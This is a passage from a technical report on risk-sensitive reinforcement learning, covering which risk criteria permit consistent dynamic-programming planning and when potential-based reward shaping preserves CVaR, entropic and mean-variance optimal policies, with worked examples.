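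They prove that the procedure works in every task only if the criterion has two properties. The first is a version of the independence axiom, under which the agent's choice in a state it reaches by chance must not depend on what would have happened elsewhere. CVaR fails in the compound gamble above. Planning backwards, the agent compares 1 with 0 in the tails state and takes the certain option, although from the start that option is worth 1 and the flip is worth 1.5.

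The second is a translation property, which requires only that adding c to two gambles never reverses their order. The translation property used in the rest of this report, ρ(G + c) = ρ(G) + c, implies this one. Reward collected on the way to a state shifts the total return of everything that follows, so an agent that forgets this reward must have preferences that don't change under shifts. The square-root agent violates this property because it prefers the certain 1 to the flip when it starts from nothing, but should take the flip if it has already collected 1.

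Marthe and colleagues show that expected return and the exponential utilities are the only continuous criteria with these two properties, up to changes that don't affect the ranking. Continuous here means that a small change in the return distribution, measured by the average distance between quantiles, makes a small change in the score. By a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, a continuous criterion with the independence property ranks gambles by E[u(G)] for some function u. The translation property then restricts u to being linear or exponential.

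Their last step is a slightly different route to the exponential. Let φ(h) be the certain amount that the agent finds as good as a fair coin flip between 0 and h. Tolerating shifts means that

½u(x) + ½u(x + h) = u(x + φ(h)) for every x.

Differentiating twice with respect to h and setting h = 0 gives u″(x) = 4φ″(0)u′(x). The solutions are the linear and exponential functions.

The theorem doesn't cover VaR, which is not continuous in this sense, but the procedure can't optimise VaR either, because VaR fails the independence property. The worst possible return is also discontinuous, because a disaster with a tiny probability can lower it a lot, but backward planning works for it. In a related result, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* reports that, under fairly general assumptions, the only criteria that depend solely on the return distribution and allow consistent planning over time are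 the entropic ones, with expected return and the worst case as their limits. If the criterion must also be coherent, only those two limits remain.

Evaluating a fixed policy is easier than finding the best one. Dynamic programming can compute the variance of a policy's return exactly, by tracking the mean and the mean square together, but it can't in general find the policy with the best mean-variance score. Marthe and colleagues also point out that learning whole return distributions doesn't enlarge the set of criteria that can be optimised exactly, though it may help in other ways. A planner can optimise CVaR exactly by adding the reward accumulated so far to the state, but this takes much more computation.

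### Discounting requires both

With a discount factor γ, the return from the current step is c + γG, where c is the current reward and G is the return from the next state. To choose correctly in the next state without looking back at earlier rewards, the agent must rank its options by c + γG in the same order as by G. Marthe and colleagues observe that the criterion therefore needs an affine property, which covers scaling as well as shifting, and that the exponential fails this because it doesn't tolerate scaling.

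Suppose the choice between the certain 1 and the coin flip comes one step after the start, with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. At that step, the certain option scores 1 and the flip 0.983, so a backward planner takes the certain 1. Measured from the start, however, the certain option scores 0.9 and the flip 0.925, so the planner has chosen the worse option. It can avoid this mistake by using a smaller β at later steps, as in the section on entropic risk, but then it no longer applies the same criterion at every step.

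Discounted planning is one case where an agent's own calculations require a criterion that tolerates both shifting and scaling. Expected return and the worst possible return both meet this requirement.

### Criteria that tolerate independent noise

Entropic risk can also be generalised by keeping its tolerance of independent noise and giving up the independence axiom. (The noise is statistically independent of the gamble, while the axiom, despite its name, is about replacing part of a gamble.) *Monotone Additive Statistics* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2024) studies monotone additive statistics, which are criteria that depend only on the return distribution, give a certain x the score x, never score a gamble below one that it dominates, and satisfy ρ(G + H) = ρ(G) + ρ(H) whenever G and H are independent. For agents that respect dominance and value every gamble the same as some certain amount,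 additivity is equivalent to tolerance of independent noise.

On bounded returns, every such criterion is a weighted average of entropic risks with different values of β. The average may include negative β, which seeks risk, and the limiting cases of expected return (β = 0), worst possible return (β = ∞) and best possible return (β = −∞). Goovaerts, Kaas and colleagues reached the same formula in 2004, but they assumed that the criterion agrees with the entropic risks whenever all of them rank two gambles the same way. Mu and colleagues derive this agreement. They show that if every entropic risk, including the limits, strictly prefers G to H, then there is some independent noise Z for which G + Z is at least as likely as H + Z to exceed any level. The criterion must then score G + Z at least as high as H + Z. Because it is additive, the score of Z cancels, so G scores at least as high as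 H.

An average of entropic risks can favour both gambling and insurance, which no single entropic risk can do. For example, an agent that gives weight 1/2 each to β = 0.05 and β = −0.05 values a 1% chance of winning 100 at 9.16 and a 1% chance of losing 100 at −9.16. It would therefore pay 1, the expected value of the prize, for the lottery ticket, and also pay 1 for insurance against the loss.

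Now require tolerance of scaling as well. Since a gamble G ties with a certain payment of ρ(G), after scaling kG must tie with kρ(G), so the criterion must have positive homogeneity. Scaling by k turns the weight at each β into weight at kβ. For the criterion to stay the same, the weight on values of β between 1 and 2 must equal the weight between 2 and 4, between 4 and 8, and so on without end. The total is 1, so each of these weights is zero. The same argument removes all other finite values of β except 0. What remains is

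ρ(G) = w₁ · (worst return) + w₂ · E[G] + w₃ · (best return),

with non-negative weights that add up to 1.

If we also require continuity, only expected return is left. Let G₁, …, Gₙ be independent copies of G. By additivity and positive homogeneity, the average (G₁ + … + Gₙ)/n has the same score as G. As n grows, the average approaches the certain amount E[G], whose score is E[G], so ρ(G) = E[G] by continuity. Benyamine and colleagues use this argument, which doesn't need the criterion to respect dominance.

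The table shows which operations leave each criterion's ranking unchanged. The last column is the independence axiom.

| Criterion | Shifting | Scaling | Independent noise | Common dilution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Entropic risk | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Square-root utility | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| E[G] − λ Var[G] | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CVaR | Yes | Yes | No | No |
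| Half expected, half worst return | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worst return | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it can create ties |

Mean-variance is missing from the formula of Mu and colleagues because it doesn't respect dominance. *Two Moments for Risk-Monotone Additive Statistics* (Whitmeyer, 2026) replaces dominance with the requirement that spreading a gamble out around the same mean never raises its score. If the criterion must also give a finite score to every return with finite variance, it must be E[G] − λ Var[G] with λ at least zero. Entropic risk doesn't qualify, since its score can be minus infinity for such returns. If the criterion must also give finite scores to some returns with infinite variance, only expected return is left.

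Allowing heavy-tailed returns has a similar effect. *Monotone additive statistics on heavy-tailed convolution semigroups* (Fritz, Mu and Tamuz, 2019) shows that expected return is then the only additive criterion that respects dominance, up to a constant factor. This rarely matters in reinforcement learning, where bounded rewards with discounting or a fixed horizon keep returns bounded.

### Planning with an uncertain model

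Benyamine and colleagues apply these results to an agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities. The agent computes the policy's expected return under each possible model, then applies ρ to the distribution of these values, so the risk comes from uncertainty about the model rather than randomness within a single run. They ask which criteria allow the usual backward equations to hold with discounted rewards, either for evaluating every fixed policy or for finding the best one.

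Either requirement forces ρ to be positively homogeneous and additive over independent quantities, because the equation multiplies the value of each next state by a discount factor and a probability, then adds the results. Entropic risk is not positively homogeneous, and CVaR is not additive over independent quantities. By the theorem of Mu and colleagues, the only criteria that respect dominance and meet both conditions are averages of the worst, expected and best values.

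The backward equations also rule out those averages, because the equations multiply an uncertain probability by an uncertain value. Benyamine and colleagues prove that ρ must then satisfy ρ(XZ) = ρ(X)ρ(Z) for independent non-negative X and Z. Suppose the criterion is half the expected value plus half the worst value, and X and Z are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Each scores 1/4, so XZ should score 1/16. But XZ has a mean of 1/4 and a minimum of 0, so it scores 1/8.

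Only the worst case, the best case and the expected value tolerate both shifting and scaling, and the expected value does so only if a new model is drawn at every step. If the model is drawn once and kept, the expected value fails too. In an example from the paper, an agent earns 1 at every step until it leaves a state, and it stays at each step with an unknown, fixed probability drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With γ = 1/2, its average value is 2 log 2, or 1.386, but substituting this value into the backward equation gives 1.347. The two differ because staying for a long time is evidence that the probability of staying is high, and the equation does not account for this.

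The remaining criteria all tolerate shifting and scaling, so a designer who plans this way can freely change the units of reward. The theorem still allows the use of CVaR over models, for which Benyamine and colleagues suggest adding information to the state, as for ordinary CVaR, or optimising the policy directly by gradient ascent.

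## Does potential-based shaping stay harmless when returns are random?

Potential-based shaping stays harmless under any static criterion that ranks policies the same way after a constant is added to every return, provided that every run starts in the same state and the potential is zero wherever a run can end. Shaping then changes the return of every trajectory by the same constant. CVaR is one such criterion, but a program that stores a CVaR-optimal policy as a function of accumulated reward has to convert the policy when shaping changes the rewards.

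### The theorem for expected return

Designers shape rewards to guide an agent towards a distant goal, but a badly chosen reward can change the task. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes an example from Randløv and Alstrøm, who in 1998 trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

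Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential-based shaping, which adds

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′, never has this effect, whatever the potential Φ. If γ = 1, the agent gains nothing by riding in a circle, because it loses on the way out what it gains on the way in. The theorem states that the original and the shaped rewards have the same optimal policies, whatever the transition probabilities. When γ = 1, it also requires that every policy eventually reaches an end state and that this state has zero potential.

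Klassen's slides give a short proof. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which says that Q*(s, a) is the average of the next reward plus γ times the best value in the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the average, gives

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max over a′ of (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ].

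This is the Bellman equation for the shaped rewards, and Q* − Φ solves it. Since Φ(s) doesn't depend on the action, the best action in each state stays the same. The same identity holds for the value of any policy, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal.

The proof takes an average at every step, so it doesn't tell us how shaping affects the spread of returns.

### Adding up the hints along one trajectory

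For a trajectory that visits s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the shaped return is

G′ = G + [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})]

= G − Φ(s₀) + γᵀΦ(s_T).

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this to a conservative force in physics, where the energy needed to move between two points doesn't depend on the path. The cancellation involves no averaging, so the identity holds for each trajectory, however random the task is.

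In tasks that end, the designer can make the final term, γᵀΦ(s_T), zero by setting the potential of every end state to zero. In tasks that never end, the term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded.

The bound on Φ is necessary. Jenner and colleagues describe a task whose states are the integers, where the agent starts at 0 and can only move away from it, to the left or right. Suppose Φ is γ⁻ⁿ at each positive integer n and zero everywhere else. The shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is then γ · γ⁻¹ = 1 for the first step to the right and 0 for every other step. This bonus for going right can change the optimal policy.

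When the final term vanishes, G′ = G − Φ(s₀). If every run also starts in the same state, shaping shifts the whole return distribution by −Φ(s₀). This leaves the optimal policy unchanged under every criterion with the translation property, including entropic risk, VaR, E[G] − λ Var[G], and all coherent risk measures, such as CVaR. If the starting state varies or end states have non-zero potentials, the amount added can differ between runs.

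Shaping can shift returns by a large amount. Ng and colleagues tested it on a grid where the agent loses 1 per step until it reaches the opposite corner, and each move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, a rough estimate of the expected return. On a 10 × 10 grid, the starting potential is −18/0.8 = −22.5, so shaping raises every return by 22.5 and brings the average close to zero. This makes no difference to a CVaR agent's choice of policy, but it can make a large difference to an agent that maximises the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation.

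### A random task with two steps

The following derivation uses γ = 1/2. On the first step, the agent receives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability and moves to a middle state. There, knowing the first reward, it chooses between a certain reward of 2 and a gamble that gives 0 or 6 with equal probability, and then the run ends. Discounting halves the second reward, so the choice adds either 1 or an equal chance of 0 or 3 to the return, as in the running example.

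Let the potential be 2 in the starting state, 3 in the middle state and 0 at the end. Shaping adds ½ × 3 − 2 = −0.5 to the first reward and 0 − 3 = −3 to the second.

| Coin | Choice | Rewards | Return | Shaped rewards | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Certain | 0, 2 | 1 | −0.5, −1 | −1 |
| 0 | Gamble, lost | 0, 0 | 0 | −0.5, −3 | −2 |
| 0 | Gamble, won | 0, 6 | 3 | −0.5, 3 | 1 |
| 2 | Certain | 2, 2 | 3 | 1.5, −1 | 1 |
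| 2 | Gamble, lost | 2, 0 | 2 | 1.5, −3 | 0 |
| 2 | Gamble, won | 2, 6 | 5 | 1.5, 3 | 3 |

Shaping lowers every return by 2, the potential of the starting state. The agent has four plans, and randomising between them never helps under the criteria below.

| Criterion | Never gamble | Gamble after a 2 | Gamble after a 0 | Always gamble | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 2 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.5 | Always gamble |
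| Entropic risk, β = 1 | 1.566 | 1.517 | 1.247 | 1.211 | Never gamble |
| CVaR, α = 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | Gamble after a 0 |
| Mean-variance, λ = 1/2 | 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.406 | 0.875 | Never gamble |
| E[G]/SD[G] | 2 | 1.372 | 1.732 | 1.387 | Never gamble |
| E[G]/SD[G], shaped | 0 | 0.152 | 0.192 | 0.277 | Always gamble |
| Quadratic utility, b = 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.475 | 1.575 | 1.55 | Gamble after a 0 |
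| Quadratic utility, b = 0.2, shaped | −0.1 | −0.025 | 0.075 | 0.15 | Always gamble |

In the first four rows, shaping lowers every score by 2 and the best plan stays the same. Under the ratio and under quadratic utility, the agent switches to always gambling.

Setting the potential of the starting state to 0 instead of 2 protects these two criteria as well. Shaping then adds 1.5 to the first reward and −3 to the second. The second counts for half, so the two cancel and every return is unchanged. Alternatively, the designer can correct for the shift of −2, which for quadratic utility means replacing b = 0.2 with 0.2/(1 − 0.4) = 1/3. The best plan is then again to gamble after a 0.

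### Potentials that change during training

Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical guarantee covers fixed potentials, whereas many current systems revise their hints during training. The intermediate terms still cancel along a trajectory if the potential depends on time. Jenner and colleagues derive the version that Devlin and Kudenko proposed in 2012, in which the hint is γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t). The total over a run is then −Φ(s₀, 0) plus a final term.

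Changing the potential during training can still mislead a risk-sensitive learner that pools runs from before and after the change. If the starting potential goes from 0 to 5 halfway through training, every later return is 5 lower than it would have been. A CVaR learner that sorts old and new returns together may then fill its worst fraction with recent runs, even if the agent has improved. Adding each run's starting potential back to its return before sorting fixes this.

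Potentials can also depend on the action, as Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan proposed in 2003. The shaping reward is then γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the next action, and its discounted sum is −Φ(s₀, a₀) plus a final term. Policies that choose different first actions can therefore have their returns shifted by different amounts. The designer can avoid this by giving all actions in the starting state the same potential.

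Reward normalisation causes a separate problem. Shaping doesn't change the spread of returns, but it does change the spread of individual rewards, and many programs divide rewards by that spread. In the two-step task, under the plan that never gambles, shaping raises the standard deviation of individual rewards from 0.87 to 1.03. If a program divides rewards by this number, shaping makes an entropic agent act as if β were 16% lower.

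### Is any other addition safe?

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that if an added reward F is not potential-based, there are tasks in which it makes the agent choose a suboptimal policy. Jenner and colleagues prove a stronger version for discounted tasks that never end and have bounded rewards, and their argument carries over to risk-sensitive criteria.

Suppose that adding F never changes the set of optimal policies, whatever the original reward is. This must also hold when the original reward is zero everywhere. Every policy is then optimal, so every policy must still be optimal when F is the only reward. Now take any two endless trajectories that start in the same state, and build a task in which the agent can follow either one with certainty. Since both must be optimal, F must give them the same discounted total. Call this common total from state s −Φ(s). Separating the first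 step from the rest of the trajectory gives

−Φ(s) = F(s, a, s′) − γΦ(s′),

which rearranges to F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). So F is potential-based, and its potential is bounded because its rewards are.

The transitions that matter in this construction are deterministic, so the agent's attitude to risk has no effect. With zero reward, every policy returns 0, so all policies tie under any criterion that depends only on the return. If F is not potential-based, adding it gives two trajectories different certain returns. Any criterion that gives a certain return c the value c, as entropic risk, CVaR and E[G] − λ Var[G] all do, then ranks one trajectory above the other.

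Suppose an agent chooses between a left route with a guaranteed return of 1 and a right route with a guaranteed return of 1.5. A bonus of 1 for stepping left raises the left route's return to 2, so the optimal route changes from right to left under the entropic, CVaR and mean-variance criteria.

If a criterion has the translation property and gives a deterministic return its own value, potential-based shaping is therefore the only addition that leaves the optimal policy unchanged in every task with a fixed starting state. Scaling the reward by k is not a counterexample, because the theorem covers adding the same F to any reward, whereas the amount scaling adds, (k − 1)R, depends on the original reward R.

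The original proof by Ng and colleagues assumes that the designer knows nothing about the transitions, so any state might follow any other. In practice the designer often knows something, for example that an agent in a grid can't jump between distant squares. Jenner and colleagues describe this knowledge as a list of the transitions that may be possible, and show that it often doesn't make more additions safe. Potential-based shaping is still the only safe addition as long as, whenever two different states may follow the same state, different actions could lead to them. A grid with unknown walls satisfies this condition.

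The condition fails when only chance decides what happens next. Some other additions are then safe for expected return, but they may not be safe for an agent that cares about risk. The coin in the two-step task is an example if we treat its two outcomes as separate states. The agent can't influence the coin, so a payment of 0 or 2 adds the same average amount to every plan, and an expected-return agent always gambles with or without it. But if the coin pays nothing, a CVaR agent with α = 1/2 never gambles, because never gambling scores 1 and the next best plan scores 0.5. If the coin pays 0 or 2, the CVaR agent gambles after a 0.

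Jenner and colleagues also give a test for whether a proposed bonus is potential-based. It compares the total discounted bonus along pairs of two-step routes with the same start and end states. If the totals differ for any pair, the bonus is not potential-based. Matching totals for every pair show that the bonus is potential-based if any two transitions out of a state can be extended to such a pair.

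### What "the same policy" means for CVaR

In the two-step task, the best plan under CVaR is to gamble after the coin pays 0 and to take the certain 2 after it pays 2. The agent is in the same middle state after either payment, so a rule that depends only on the state can't describe this plan.

Bäuerle and Ott solved this problem in 2011, in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*. Muni and colleagues present the method for returns. It starts from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. For a fixed threshold η, the agent only has to minimise the expected amount by which the return G falls below η. This shortfall is (G + z)₋, where z starts at −η and x₋ = max(−x, 0).

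Now suppose the agent receives a reward r, and let G₁ be the return from the next state onwards. Then

G + z = r + γG₁ + z = γ( G₁ + (r + z)/γ ).

The agent therefore faces the same kind of problem in the next state, with z replaced by z′ = (r + z)/γ. Muni and colleagues call z the budget. When z is negative, its absolute value is how much the agent still needs to reach the threshold, measured in units of reward at the current step. The state and the budget are all the agent needs to know about the past.

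In the two-step task with α = 1/2, the best threshold is 3, so the budget starts at −3. If the coin pays 0, the budget becomes (0 − 3)/½ = −6, and the agent needs 6 more, which only the gamble can provide. If the coin pays 2, the budget becomes (2 − 3)/½ = −2, and the certain 2 is exactly enough. In the middle state with budget z, the agent does best to gamble if z is below −4 and to take the certain 2 if z is between −4 and 0. If z is 0 or more, both choices are equally good.

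Shaping changes the budgets. Since it lowers every return by Φ(s₀), it also lowers the best threshold by Φ(s₀), so the budget starts at z + Φ(s₀) instead of z. If the shaped budget in state s is z + Φ(s), then after the next step it is

( r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + z + Φ(s) )/γ = (r + z)/γ + Φ(s′) = z′ + Φ(s′).

The shaped budget z̃ is therefore always the original budget z plus the potential Φ(s) of the current state. If π(s, z) is the best action under the original rewards, then π(s, z̃ − Φ(s)) is the best action under the shaped rewards. The agent takes the same actions after the same events, but its stored policy has different entries.

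In the example, the shaped budget starts at −3 + 2 = −1. It becomes −3 if the coin pays 0 and 1 if it pays 2, each 3 more than the original budgets of −6 and −2. A program that looks these numbers up in the old table without converting them takes the certain 2 at −3, when it should gamble. At 1, both choices have the same value in the table. With either choice there, the agent's CVaR of the original returns is 1 instead of 1.5.

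The same mistake can happen in reverse if a designer trains an agent with shaped rewards and then runs it with the original ones. The simplest precaution is to always calculate the budget from the original rewards.

In a task that never ends, subtracting a constant c from every reward also raises every budget by c/(1 − γ), because it is the same as shaping with a potential of c/(1 − γ) in every state. This matters for the planning method of Muni and colleagues, because the basic form of its error bounds assumes that no reward is positive. They note that subtracting a constant from every reward satisfies this assumption without changing the optimal CVaR policy.

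### Shaping the CVaR problem itself

For a given starting budget, Bäuerle and Ott's method turns the search for the best policy into an ordinary expected-return problem over states and budgets. The rewards in this problem are hard to learn from because they are all zero until the run ends, when the agent is penalized for its shortfall. In a task that never ends, the agent never receives this penalty.

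Muni and colleagues show that this also limits the usual method of calculating values, which starts from a guess and applies the Bellman equation repeatedly. With Bäuerle and Ott's equation, the method reaches the right answer only if the guess belongs to a narrow class of unbounded functions. The only bounded solution is zero everywhere, so a program that starts with all its estimates at zero learns nothing.

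Their remedy is to pay the agent at every step, with the reward

r̃ = z₋ − (r + z)₋.

This is how much the latest reward reduces the shortfall, before any further rewards arrive. The values are now bounded by the largest possible return, and repeated updates from any bounded guess converge to the correct values.

Muni and colleagues derive this reward by rearranging the CVaR formula. The following derivation shows that it is potential-based shaping, applied to the problem over states and budgets, with potential Φ(s, z) = −z₋. Since z′ = (r + z)/γ,

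γΦ(s′, z′) − Φ(s, z) = −γ((r + z)/γ)₋ + z₋ = z₋ − (r + z)₋ = r̃.

The original rewards in this problem are zero, so shaping supplies the whole reward. This may seem to contradict the theorem, which implies that an agent with no reward except shaping should be indifferent between all policies. The explanation is that the potential is unbounded, because dividing by γ at every step can make the budget grow without limit. The final term in the sum therefore doesn't vanish. After T steps, the dense rewards add up to

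−γᵀ(z_T)₋ + (z₀)₋,

and since γᵀz_T is the starting budget plus the return so far, the total approaches −(G + z₀)₋ + (z₀)₋. The first part is the shortfall that the agent should minimise, and the second is the same for every policy with the same starting budget.

Muni and colleagues illustrate this with a short trajectory in which γ = 1/2, the budget starts at 0 and the rewards are 1, −3, 1 and then 0 forever. The dense rewards are 0, −1, 1 and then 0 forever. Both sequences have a discounted return of −0.25, so the shortfall below 0 is 0.25.

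In the two-step task, the dense rewards make the best CVaR plan optimal for an agent that maximises expected reward. When the budget is −6, the certain option gives 2 and the gamble gives 0 or 6, with an average of 3, so the agent gambles. When the budget is −2, the certain option still gives 2, but the gamble gives 0 or 2, because the agent needs no more than 2. The gamble's average is now 1, so the agent takes the certain option.

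The constant (z₀)₋ matters when the agent chooses its starting budget. Two starting budgets are like two starting states with different potentials, so the program has to undo the shift before comparing them. Muni and colleagues do this by subtracting z₋/α in the final formula,

CVaR = max over z of { v(s₀, z)/α − z − z₋/α },

where v(s₀, z) is the best expected total of dense rewards. For the two-step task at z = −3, v is 2.25 and the formula gives 4.5 + 3 − 6 = 1.5, as in the table. Without the last term, the expression would grow without limit as z fell. The program would choose a threshold above every possible return, and the agent would become risk-neutral.

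After discounting, the dense reward equals the reward Mead and colleagues use to cap returns, with the cap at −z₀. They adjust a single cap during training. Muni and colleagues avoid having to guess a cap by learning the best policy for every starting budget at once and then picking the best one.

They can do this efficiently because the current budget and the reward determine the next budget exactly, so each transition the agent experiences can update the estimates for all budgets. Budgets outside the range of possible returns need no separate entries. Above the range, the agent can't fall short, so all actions tie. Below it, the agent can't reach the threshold, so it maximises expected return.

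The budget is continuous, so the program rounds it to a grid. With grid spacing Δ, the error in the optimal CVaR is at most γΔ/((1 − γ)α). At γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, a spacing of 0.01 allows an error of up to 1.8. The range the grid must cover is proportional to the largest single reward. Shaping the original task with large potentials can therefore widen that range and, with the same number of grid points, make the approximation worse, even though it leaves the exact optimum unchanged.

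Muni and colleagues tested the method on a small map where a robot loses 1 per step and 10 for entering a crater, and sometimes moves in an unintended direction. They used 5,000 budget values and 10 random seeds, and ran each policy 10,000 times. One version of the algorithm was given the transition probabilities, while the other learned from experience. Each needed a single training run to produce policies for every α from 0.01 to 1. As α fell, the robot entered fewer craters and the worst returns improved. At low α, both versions had a higher CVaR than the risk-neutral policy. Their results were close except at α between 0.5 and 0.6. In that range, the best route changes from a short corridor to a longer, safer path, and the learned policies varied more between seeds.

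These results support the theory on a problem small enough for a table to hold every state and budget. Muni and colleagues compared their method with a risk-neutral policy rather than with Bäuerle and Ott's sparse rewards, so the results don't measure how much the dense rewards speed up learning. They have not yet tested the method with neural networks.

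## When does shaping or averaging change the risk-sensitive optimum?

Shaping can change the risk-sensitive optimum when it adds different amounts to different runs. The policy that maximizes expected return often stays the same, because the amounts may still have the same average under every policy. The amounts can differ if runs start in different states, if they end in states with non-zero potential, or if the discount factor used for shaping differs from the one in the return. They can also differ if a program averages the shaping reward over next states, or if the potential is itself random. Calculations below without a cited source are derived here.

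### Runs that start in different states

Suppose a run starts in state A or state B with equal probability. The return from B is always 10. From A, the agent chooses between a certain return of 1 and a fair coin flip that returns 0 or 4. If end states have zero potential, the shaping rewards along a run add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. With Φ(A) = −9 and Φ(B) = 0, shaping adds 9 to every return from A and nothing to the returns from B.

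| Criterion | Certain | Flip | Certain, shaped | Flip, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 5.5 | 6 | 10 | 10.5 |
| CVaR, α = 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Mean-variance, λ = 1/2 | −4.625 | −3 | 10 | 9.375 |
| Entropic risk, β = 1 | 1.693 | 1.368 | 10 | 9.824 |

Shaping makes the CVaR and mean-variance agents switch from the flip to the certain option. Before shaping, the runs from B fill the better half of the distribution, so the CVaR agent compares only the average returns from A, which are 2 for the flip and 1 for the certain option. After shaping, the runs from A return about as much as those from B, and the flip's lower outcome, now 9, is the worst result overall. For the mean-variance agent, the gap in average return between the two starts originally favored the flip, because it added 16 to the variance under the flip and 20.25 under the certain option. After shaping, the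 certain option leaves no gap.

Under both criteria, the best choice at A depends on what happens at B. *Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that part of an optimal risk-sensitive policy may not be optimal on its own.

Entropic risk avoids the problem, because shaping only multiplies each start's term by a positive number:

E[exp(−βG′)] = ½ exp(βΦ(A)) E[exp(−βG) | A] + ½ exp(βΦ(B)) E[exp(−βG) | B].

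The agent tries to minimize this sum. If it can choose its actions separately for each start, it minimizes each expectation on its own, and the factors in front don't change which actions are best.

Shaping can make the entropic agent switch actions if the agent must use one rule for both starting states. Suppose A and B are equally likely and the agent can't tell them apart. Action X returns 2 from A and 0 from B, while action Y returns 0 from A and 1.5 from B. At β = 1, X scores 0.566 and Y scores 0.492. With Φ(A) = −1 and Φ(B) = 0, the scores become 0.645 and 1.219, so the agent switches to Y. An expected-return agent chooses X with or without shaping. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, point out that the guarantee for expected return covers policies based on only part of the state, since the shaping rewards cancel along every trajectory.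 Shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount, the average starting potential E[Φ(s₀)].

The simplest remedy is a potential with the same value k in every starting state, which Skalse and colleagues call k-initial. Shaping then shifts every return by the same constant, −k. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's potentials have this property. Their agent crosses a small grid whose walls change from run to run. The potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by the distance at the start, so every run starts with a potential of −1.

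Another option is to add a common start state with zero potential, from which chance moves the agent to A or B. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use this method to remove the constant −E[Φ(s₀)] from expected returns. It also works for risk, because the shaping reward of γΦ(A) for moving to A cancels the later shaping rewards, which add up to −γΦ(A). The extra step discounts every return by γ, so an entropic agent needs β/γ in place of β.

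The designer can also judge risk separately for each start and then average the scores. Shaping then lowers the score at each start s₀ by Φ(s₀) under every policy. But this is a different objective. At A alone, the flip has a CVaR of 0 and the certain option has a CVaR of 1, so the agent takes the certain option with or without shaping, whereas the original CVaR agent flips. The choice of objective depends on whether the designer cares about bad runs overall or about bad luck after a given start.

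If the starting potentials must differ, their range limits the loss for a monotone criterion with the translation property. The shaped return lies between G − M and G − m, where M and m are the highest and lowest starting potentials, so every policy's score changes by between −M and −m. The policy that is best after shaping is therefore at most M − m worse than the original optimum. In the example, the CVaR agent loses 1, and the limit is 9.

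### Potentials that remain at the end

If a run ends after T steps in a state with a non-zero potential, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) stays in its return. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that this term can change the optimal policy even for expected return. In the paper's example, the agent chooses between an end state with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000 and another with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the end state with a reward of 0 whenever γ is above 10/99. The example is deterministic, so shaping changes the optimum in the same way under every criterion discussed so far.

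Potential-based shaping can also leave expected returns unchanged and still change a risk-averse agent's choice. In the earlier choice between a certain 1 and a fair coin flip for 0 or 3, with γ = 1, suppose the certain option ends in one of two states with equal probability, with potentials 2 and −2, and the flip ends in a state with zero potential. The leftover potential averages zero for both options, so their expected returns don't change. But the certain option now returns 3 or −1. Its score falls from 1 to −1 under CVaR with α = 1/2, to −0.325 under entropic risk with β = 1, and to −1 under mean-variance with λ = 1/2. The flip still scores 0, 0.645 and 0.375, so all three agents switch to it.

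Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state a run stops. Another run that passes through the same state without stopping can still use the ordinary potential there. He had earlier proposed making the last shaping reward zero, but that doesn't work because the remaining shaping rewards add up to γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_{T−1}) − Φ(s₀), which still depends on the state before the last.

The rule also covers runs that stop at a time limit, and Müller and Kudenko (2025) likewise ask for zero potential there in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the ordinary potential. With their limit of 324 steps and γ = 0.99, the leftover shaping term is at most 4% of the largest potential. With a limit of 50 steps it could reach 61%, and without discounting it doesn't shrink at all. A CVaR agent is especially affected,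 because runs that time out are often among the worst. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, an agent that should be indifferent between two failed runs will prefer the one that ends closer to the goal.

Whether the potential should be zero at the time limit depends on how the learner handles that limit. A learner that scores complete runs, such as the CVaR policy gradient, needs a zero potential there. Other learners treat the limit as an interruption and add an estimate of the value that would have followed. In the shaped task, this estimate is already lower by Φ(s_T), which cancels the leftover shaping term, so setting the potential to zero would create an error.

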